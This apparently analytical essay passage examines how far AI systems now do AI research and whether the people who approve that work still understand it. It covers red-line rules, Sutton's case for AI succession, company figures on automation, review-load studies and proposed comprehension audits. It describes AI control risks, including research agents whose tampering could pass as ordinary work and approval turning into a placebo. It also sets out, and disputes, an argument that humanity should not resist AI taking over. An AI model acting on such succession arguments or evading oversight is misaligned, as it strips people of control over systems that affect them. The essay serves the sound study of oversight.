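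According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders warned that same month that automated research might accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control its pace, so that slowing down would be possible. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, had deferred their own experiments when they asked others to do the same.

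Molecular biologists could stop their research by refusing to do it, but AI researchers can do this only while companies still need them. A voluntary pause by scientists would therefore be most effective before AI takes over their work.

### Does approval without understanding count?

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would bar any AI system that could replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among the signatories, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The rule explicitly covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company can't avoid it by arguing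 that a model which builds its successor has not changed itself.

A company's agents could design, train and test a successor with little human involvement. An executive might approve each step after reading only the agents' summary, and an engineer might switch on the machines. Read literally, the rule allows this, because the approval is explicit and the engineer has assisted. It does not require the executive to understand what she approved.

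Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approval without comprehension "meaningless" in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, and argue that following the rule meaningfully requires human understanding and accountability. The rest of the 2024 statement supports their reading. The signatories wanted AI systems to be *unable* to improve themselves without approval, and a reviewer who approves everything would not stop any system from improving itself. They also wanted developers to prove convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, which would be an odd requirement if nobody had to understand the proof.

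A patient doesn't have to be able to perform an operation to give valid consent to it, but she does need to know what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Someone who approves a new model should likewise know what has changed, what evidence there is that the model is safe, and how to reverse the decision. Bodkin and colleagues would demand a thorough understanding of an experiment's design, but they don't expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which the whole industry struggles to do.

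The word "assistance" also makes the rule stricter, because it seems to forbid fully automated self-improvement even if people understand and approve it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the target as systems that can improve "autonomously". But the rule doesn't specify how much people must help, and if as little as supplying electricity counts, every company complies.

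The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) drops the 2024 rule's requirement that people help. It would forbid fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". A company that could reliably monitor and stop its AI would meet this standard even if no person took part in the research, but it would break the 2024 rule. If a company's executive approved every step but the company couldn't stop the process once it had begun, it might comply with the letter of the 2024 rule while violating the declaration. The declaration's rule is better suited to preserving control, as long as the people monitoring the AI can tell when to halt it.

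Someone other than the developer would also have to judge whether it complied. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers demonstrate to national authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines. That would make it harder to pass off a rubber stamp as real approval, as long as the authorities had the expertise to tell the difference.

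### The case for succession

All these rules assume that people ought to stay in charge. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not resist it. He gave a version of the argument in four steps on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025:

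1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed present-day humanity. He adds that people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly imagined intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). If knowledge and intelligence are what make the future valuable, it may not matter much whether they continue in human bodies. Insisting that humans stay in charge might even be a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

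Even if the four steps show that succession is inevitable, they don't show that it would be good. Death is inevitable, and people still have good reason to postpone it. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries have agreed on limits to nuclear and biological weapons without sharing a government. Sutton could reply that these limits are fragile and that people would do better to prepare for a good transition than to resist one they can't prevent. But anyone who wants the transition to go well needs some influence over what the successors are like, so they must keep some control over how people and machines build them.

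People also expect their children to inherit some of their values and to let them live out their lives in peace. Nothing guarantees that AI systems will do either. Defenders of succession can answer that values have always changed between generations, and that our ancestors would disapprove of much that we do. That is true, but those ancestors raised their children and argued with them, and values usually changed slowly enough for people to adapt.

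Another worry is that the successors might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Replacing people with AI systems that have no experiences would destroy most of what makes the future worth having. But if the systems do have experiences, perhaps richer than ours, keeping them permanently subordinate could be a serious wrong. Nobody yet knows how to settle this. A society that waits can still hand over power later, but it may be unable to take that power back.

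Even worthy successors would not have the right to displace people alive now. I may believe that another family would make better use of my neighbour's house, but that doesn't entitle me to give it to them. Someone who holds Sutton's view can therefore welcome a gradual and voluntary succession while opposing a company that starts one without asking anybody.

### The cost of delay

Waiting has drawbacks, however. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might make it possible to save many of them. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that preventing AI from saving lives is "a form of murder". Without going that far, one can accept that if keeping people in the research delays a cure for cancer by a year, patients will die that year whom the cure could have saved.

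A rough calculation shows how the costs compare. Let N be the number of people alive, L the number of lives that advanced AI would save each year, and r the amount by which a year's delay would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. If every life counts equally and people not yet born don't count, the delay saves more lives than it costs when:

r × N > L

If 8 billion people are alive and AI would prevent half of all deaths, L is 30 million and the break-even value of r is 0.375%. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction from, say, 5% to 4.6%, but not if the companies spent the year making their models more capable and learned nothing about safety.

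Keeping people in the research need not delay progress by a year, though. If human review added one day to every three-month training run, a year's progress would take about four days longer. On the same assumptions, the review would be justified if it reduced the risk by just over 0.004 percentage points.

These results depend heavily on whose lives one counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if all the people who could live in the future count, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered only people who already exist. He found that if superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, they might do well to accept even a high risk of catastrophe, because they would die without it anyway. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy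 was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

Developers may also be able to avoid part of the trade-off by using existing models for medical research while keeping people closely involved in building the next ones. More capable models would probably be better at medical research, but their discoveries would still have to go through clinical trials, so a year's delay in AI might delay cures by less than a year. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress would bring forward destructive capabilities, possibly before anyone has developed defences against them.

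Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. But patients decide about their own surgery. A 70-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for a chance of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old might not, and a company that develops superintelligence decides for both of them. Those who favour speed can fairly reply that a delay also decides for both, and that the 70-year-old may die before it ends.

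That gives governments a reason to ask for effective oversight. A researcher who understands an experiment and can stop it may reduce the risk by enough to justify making the 70-year-old wait longer, but the delay makes nobody safer if she approves everything she is sent.

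## How much of AI research people still do

A rule that keeps people in AI research preserves more if they still do much of the work. Their share varies by stage of research, and most of the figures come from companies that gain when investors think their models are powerful. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by frontier developers on how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements started as an AI system's idea. Outsiders have only the figures companies chose to publish and a few independent tests.

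### Writing code

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company's engineers added to their shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said AI generated 50% of Google's new code in 2026, up from just over a quarter in October 2024. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's covers the whole company, where most programmers don't build AI models, and the companies may count AI-written code differently.

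The 80% figure is probably too low. It counts only merged lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude, and those records miss some of Claude's work. The lines not attributed to Claude also include files that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. A model may write 300 lines where a careful programmer would have written 80. Some of the extra code also goes into tools and clean-up that nobody would have attempted before.

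Together, the two figures suggest that people now write very little code by hand. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then, and one Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about five months. So much of the remaining 20% is probably machine-generated too.

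Instead of counting lines, a company can ask staff how much more they produce. The median answer from 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026 was a fourfold gain, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of the company's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed.

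None of these measures shows who decided what the code should do. Claude could write all the code an engineer merges whether the engineer specified every function or only typed "make this faster". Staff at Anthropic don't all agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than people's in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company expects that once the two are equal, people will stop writing code and only review it.

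### Running experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

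If the original program took 52 minutes, it would take about 17 minutes after Opus 4's changes, 13 after the researcher's and one after Mythos Preview's. The size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains frontier models, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its next Claude 52 times faster. Anthropic says that comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same task is more informative than the size of the speedup. But the comparison with a person doesn't show what a researcher could achieve in a month.

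Agents have also taken over some of the routine work around experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers increasingly use them to monitor runs and solve technical problems. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more of them on average than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. Agents may not account for all of the increase, because the company's compute had also grown significantly.

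Anthropic made a more striking claim in a video it showed prospective investors in November 2026. In transcript extracts published by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown says that preparing Claude to run on a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months. He says that in 2026 the company asked Mythos to do it for chips made by AMD, and that it took three days "with basically no human intervention". This was a large and valuable piece of engineering, but Anthropic was trying to sell shares, and Brown didn't explain what people still did. The goal was also clear from the start, since Claude would either run on the chips or not.

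### Choosing the next step

Researchers also have to decide what to try when the answer isn't obvious. To measure how well models do this, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a step that temporarily sent the session off course. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

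The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%, or about 17 more moments.

This does not show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. The company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

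Ordinary research includes both kinds of moment, in unknown proportions. If they were equally common and the 20% figure applied to Mythos Preview, the model's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time. For it to be better more than half the time, the researcher would have to be going wrong in more than about two-thirds of cases.

The judge may distort both results. It is a Claude model, so it may favour suggestions that resemble its own reasoning. It also had the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. That makes the suggestion look better when the researcher's choice led to a detour and worse when it led to a success, so the 64% may be too high and the 20% too low.

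The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage, because the models were tested on the same moments. They are getting better at small decisions within projects that someone else chose.

### Leading a task from start to finish

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers larger pieces of work. The share of the company's AI research at level 4 of Epoch AI's scale, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might overrate work that resembles its own or miss a decision that people made in conversation and never wrote down.

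The 26% is consistent with Claude writing over 80% of the code, because it is closer to a measure of who runs the task than of who writes the code. Claude can write every line of a program while a person decides what each part should do and how the parts fit together, and Epoch AI would rate that as collaborating, not leading.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. The agents' success rate rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which might be a brief clarification or a rescue from a serious mistake. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left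 out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Anthropic's numbers look better partly because it measures something different. It reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions and counted a success only when Claude needed no correction. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if someone had to step in. Anthropic also sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would take. These figures therefore don't show that one company's agents are more independent than the other's.

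OpenAI also found that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse, and the total includes work that came to nothing.

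AI use also varied widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, so some of the gap may reflect different jobs. But the gap also suggests that a minority have handed over much more of their work to AI than their colleagues have.

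OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text that its agents produce, but this is weak evidence that AI has little influence on planning, because a decision can take very few words. A researcher might ask an agent which of five experiments looks most promising and get a one-line answer that determines the next week's work, while the code for the experiment runs to thousands of lines.

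### An outside test on unpublished research

Most tests of automated research give an agent a score to improve. An open-ended question has no such score, so somebody has to judge the answer, and conference reviewers are unreliable judges. In 2025, the developers of an AI system, AI Scientist-v2, submitted three papers it had written to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The results implied that a new committee would have rejected about half of the papers NeurIPS accepted.

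Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main question from a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and asked some of the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had themselves worked on the question for months.

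They did this with two papers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to tell when the data fed to a model that predicts from tables no longer resemble the data it was meant for. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, chips for experiments, and internet access.

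The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the research team had to fix only one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' first ideas, then dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't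 help, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents hadn't tried to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found that the agents had abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents failed at judgement, particularly at knowing which results to trust and when to stop. These are two parts of direction-setting, and people had already done the third by choosing the problem. In the August experiment at Anthropic, where the agents could see from benchmarks how well they were doing, the same model had outscored experienced safety researchers.

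AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to rethink their methods. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research, and progress could be quick. But they add that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

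Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the study's lead authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that AI will keep needing people. They reduced the risk of bias by publishing the reviews and recording their collaborators' predictions in advance. A repeat of one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

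Companies have since released several newer models, which might do better. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at frontier companies is open-ended in this way. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents that fail this test could still speed up AI development a great deal, though they would still need someone who could tell a dead end from a result.

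### The ratings of late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, falls below the "High" threshold.

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined a "High" rating as meaning that a model's effect was equivalent to giving each of the company's researchers a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A model can meet this definition while people direct everything it does. A separate "Critical" level covered fully automated AI research.

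The five tests behind the new rating also measure how well a model can assist researchers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of them. The model has to find out why some of OpenAI's experiments failed, write a program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, and cut the time needed to train a small language model. It also has to improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and build models that compete with reference solutions on data from machine-learning competitions. Each test has a known answer or a score. A model could do very well on all of them and still abandon a good idea after five hours, as the agent working on personas did.

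Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold that likewise concerns how much AI speeds up progress, not how much of the work people still do. METR had argued that Anthropic's February risk report did not account for how much AI research could accelerate before AI did all of the work.

### What people do and what they approve

The table shows roughly how people and AI divide the work, judging mainly by the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI.

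| Stage | AI's part by late 2026 | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Suggests ideas | Decide |
| Designing experiments | Designs them well when someone has fixed the goal and the score | Design or redirect the open-ended ones |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Specify and approve |
| Running experiments | Runs and monitors many of them, and fixes many failures | Set limits and step in when agents get stuck |
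| Analysing results | Finds patterns and criticises drafts | Decide which results to trust and when to give up |
| Releasing models | Helps with testing | Decide |

Writing code is the part of AI research where people have come closest to only approving AI's work, and running experiments is heading the same way. People still set most of the research direction. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. Undisclosed ones could exist, because companies use their models internally before releasing them and don't have to describe everything the models do. There is also much less evidence about Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers than about Anthropic and OpenAI.

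The stages that people only approve are important. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who took control of an agent could subtly influence later systems. OpenAI acknowledges a similar danger from the model itself, whose tampering could look like ordinary work.

At Anthropic, AI went from writing a few per cent of the code to writing most of it in about 15 months, and the share of work that Claude leads grew at least 26-fold in six months. These figures are a poor guide to what comes next. If Claude's share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028, but if it kept multiplying at the rate seen between February and August, it would reach 100% by mid-November 2026. The remaining tasks may also be harder than those Claude already leads, and even at 100%,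 a person would still approve each task.

Nobody has comparable trend data for setting research direction. Anthropic's test on 129 moments shows improvement over five months, but only in small choices within a project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers, which would show whether agents have become better at judging when a question has been answered satisfactorily.

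## Whether people understand the work they approve

People who approve research done by AI control it only as far as they understand it. They may fail to understand it because it is too hard or because there is too much of it. Research on scalable oversight grew out of the worry that the work would be too hard. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand.

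Suppose an engineer writes 500 lines of code a day, and a colleague spends an hour reading them. Output then rises eightfold, as the number of lines merged per engineer did at Anthropic, but the code is no harder and the colleague still has an hour. At the same pace, she can read 500 of the 4,000 lines, or an eighth. If she looks at all of them, she has less than a second for each line, down from about seven.

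If people used to read everything, and output grows by a factor of k while reading time grows by a factor of t, the share they read falls to t/k. Engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it. If output grows eightfold and an engineer reads for five hours a day instead of one, she gets through five-eighths of the code.

### What automation does to the people who check it

More reading time helps only if reviewers can still recognise a fault. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this ability tends to fade. Engineers who automate an industrial plant usually leave the operator two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose the skill to do so. They also need more skill than before, because the machine tends to fail when something unusual has happened. And people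 can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing changes.

Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant cope better than their successors will, because they used to run it by hand. AI companies may have the same problem. The engineers who now approve Claude's code learned to judge code by writing it, and the people who replace them may never have done so.

Even a skilled reviewer may rely on a machine's reports instead of looking for herself. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people to act on a machine's mistaken advice and to miss problems that the machine doesn't flag. A researcher might scale up a method because an agent wrongly reported that it worked, or overlook test questions in the training data because no warning appeared.

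Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that students and airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automated aids in simulated flights checked the aids more often and made fewer errors. This is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to check more. But conscientious people may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so telling a careless reviewer that she is accountable might have a smaller effect.

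Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects how well people learn the skills that reviewers need. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions, partly because syntax errors are easy to fix with AI.

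The programmers with AI scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so a typical programmer with AI would have outscored only about 23% of those without it. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

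The way people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result averaged 86% on the quiz. Those who handed over the whole task finished fastest but averaged 39%. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors were the slowest and had the lowest average, 24%. But Shen and Tamkin sorted only 26 people into six patterns of use, or about four per pattern. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions about the code may already have been better programmers.

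The experiment measured how well people learn something new in about half an hour, so it can't show whether experts forget what they already know. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI often improves people's immediate performance, while their later performance without it stays flat or gets worse, depending on how they use it. The paper argues that existing data show much more about how people use the skills they have than about whether the next generation is acquiring them. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

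Some programmers report the opposite experience. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers also reported learning new skills. They may well be right, but a survey can't show whether they learned a skill or can get the new results only with AI. Shen and Tamkin could make that distinction because they didn't allow anyone to use AI on their quiz.

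### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the shared code. The average number per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. By comparing developers before and after they adopted AI with colleagues in the same months, the paper estimates that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase.

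The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but its number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table applies the reported percentages to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
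| Not reviewed by another person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but about nine times as many went through without any human review. The share of changes that received a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't show how many reviewers had stopped reading. The share of changes reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

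The company's code did not get obviously worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also counts against the view that less human review must mean more faults.

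But these measures don't capture every defect, or how hard the code will be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also rose by a factor of 2.6, more than pull requests overall, and the company's records don't show whether the bugs were old or new. Even if the code was just as good, its developers may have understood less of it, and nobody has a reason to check that while the code works.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in 2,135 open-source AI projects, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted 2.8 times as much code by the end. Human reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes with no detectable use of AI and 1.4 on changes with detectable use.

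Much of this apparent collapse in attention comes from pull requests getting larger. Judging by the monthly figures, reviewers wrote about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of about a quarter. Over the same period, the average size of pull requests without detectable AI use rose from about 370 lines to 600. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which may not need a careful reading.

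People also continued to review about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their number of pull requests.

Human review fell most for the 42 most prolific accounts, each of which had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' accepted pull requests in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume and did not establish how much they used AI, so the finding is better evidence for their argument that high volume overwhelms review than for any claim about AI-written code.

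Neither study covers work inside a frontier developer. No such company publishes measurements of how well its staff understand AI's work, so outsiders have to rely on what employees say. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people there are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research, and that he hardly looks at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

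These are a few people's impressions, and Selsam's comes from a personal statement about AI risk, where one would expect the more worrying examples. But companies and their staff have little to gain from saying they don't understand their own work. The remarks also describe people who have stopped reading the code, and none of the three says it has become too advanced for them.

### When approval becomes a placebo

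*Position* (Lin et al., 2026) uses the term Cognitive Integrity Threshold for the point below which a reviewer understands too little for her approval to add anything. Below it, people may still be called overseers, but they can no longer verify, contest or revise what AI has done. Whether people stay above it depends on their ability to verify results, on tools that preserve their understanding, and on institutions that support both. The paper proposes regular checks in which people show, without help from AI, what they understand.

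The threshold is a useful idea, but nobody has measured it, and it can't be the same for every task. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they are trying to understand, and why. An engineer deciding whether to stop a training run may only need to know that its error rate is climbing, but she would need to know much more to certify that the resulting model is safe.

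*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI model for research work, describes in detail people close to this threshold. The team, which has members at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied its own project using 769 task records from 56 participants. Humans had formal control of most decisions, making the final choice in 93% of those about goals and 85.5% of those about methods.

But those choices depended on more and more work that nobody had watched. Over four weeks in August and September 2026, the typical number of actions an agent took per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5. Participants said they could not feasibly have done a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks without AI, though a person had still chosen the goal in 95% of these cases. The team warns that people could end up as reviewers who can only say "yes", and that human involvement may then "serve as a placebo".

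The team's own evidence suggests that people still understood at least some of the work they approved. When participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task, they said that a person had helped to resolve it 76% of the time. In about a third of all cases, the person had diagnosed the problem or changed the method, which is hard to do without understanding the work. Participants may have remembered their own part too favorably, but approval alone would not have resolved these difficulties.

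### How a comprehension audit works

Researchers can approve AI's work without understanding it, so a company can't measure their understanding by counting approvals. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which independent experts ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that research.

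The auditors first choose contributions to examine, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers comment less. They study the code, the results and the records of past decisions before telling anyone. Then they call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to study work they should already understand.

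The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on the answers. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after approving the work.

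Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software tries out many training settings and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague checks the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one on tests it never reached. Nobody knows whether this has happened, so the team fails, even though its other records had looked healthy and a person had reviewed every change.

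The auditors grade a team on whether it thoroughly understands the design, the code and the research process, and knows the findings and their analysis well. Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it, but nobody has to know everything. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* adds that a group understands something collectively only if its members can find and combine what each of them knows, and can still do so as people leave. AI may weaken this ability too. An Anthropic employee recalled that asking a colleague for help with a script used to create "a little mutual awareness", which is lost when Claude helps instead.

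The audit tests whether people understand their work, so someone who showed poor judgement can still pass. In another fictional case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again under different conditions and reports only the second result. That was bad science, but she can explain exactly what she did and admits that she can't justify leaving out the first result. She passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues think that failing people for such mistakes would encourage them to hide problems.

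A team may pass, fail, or pass on condition that it fills certain gaps by a deadline. After a failure, the company must hold back every system that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm that the team understands the contribution. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board. Managers may not punish individuals for a failed audit, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

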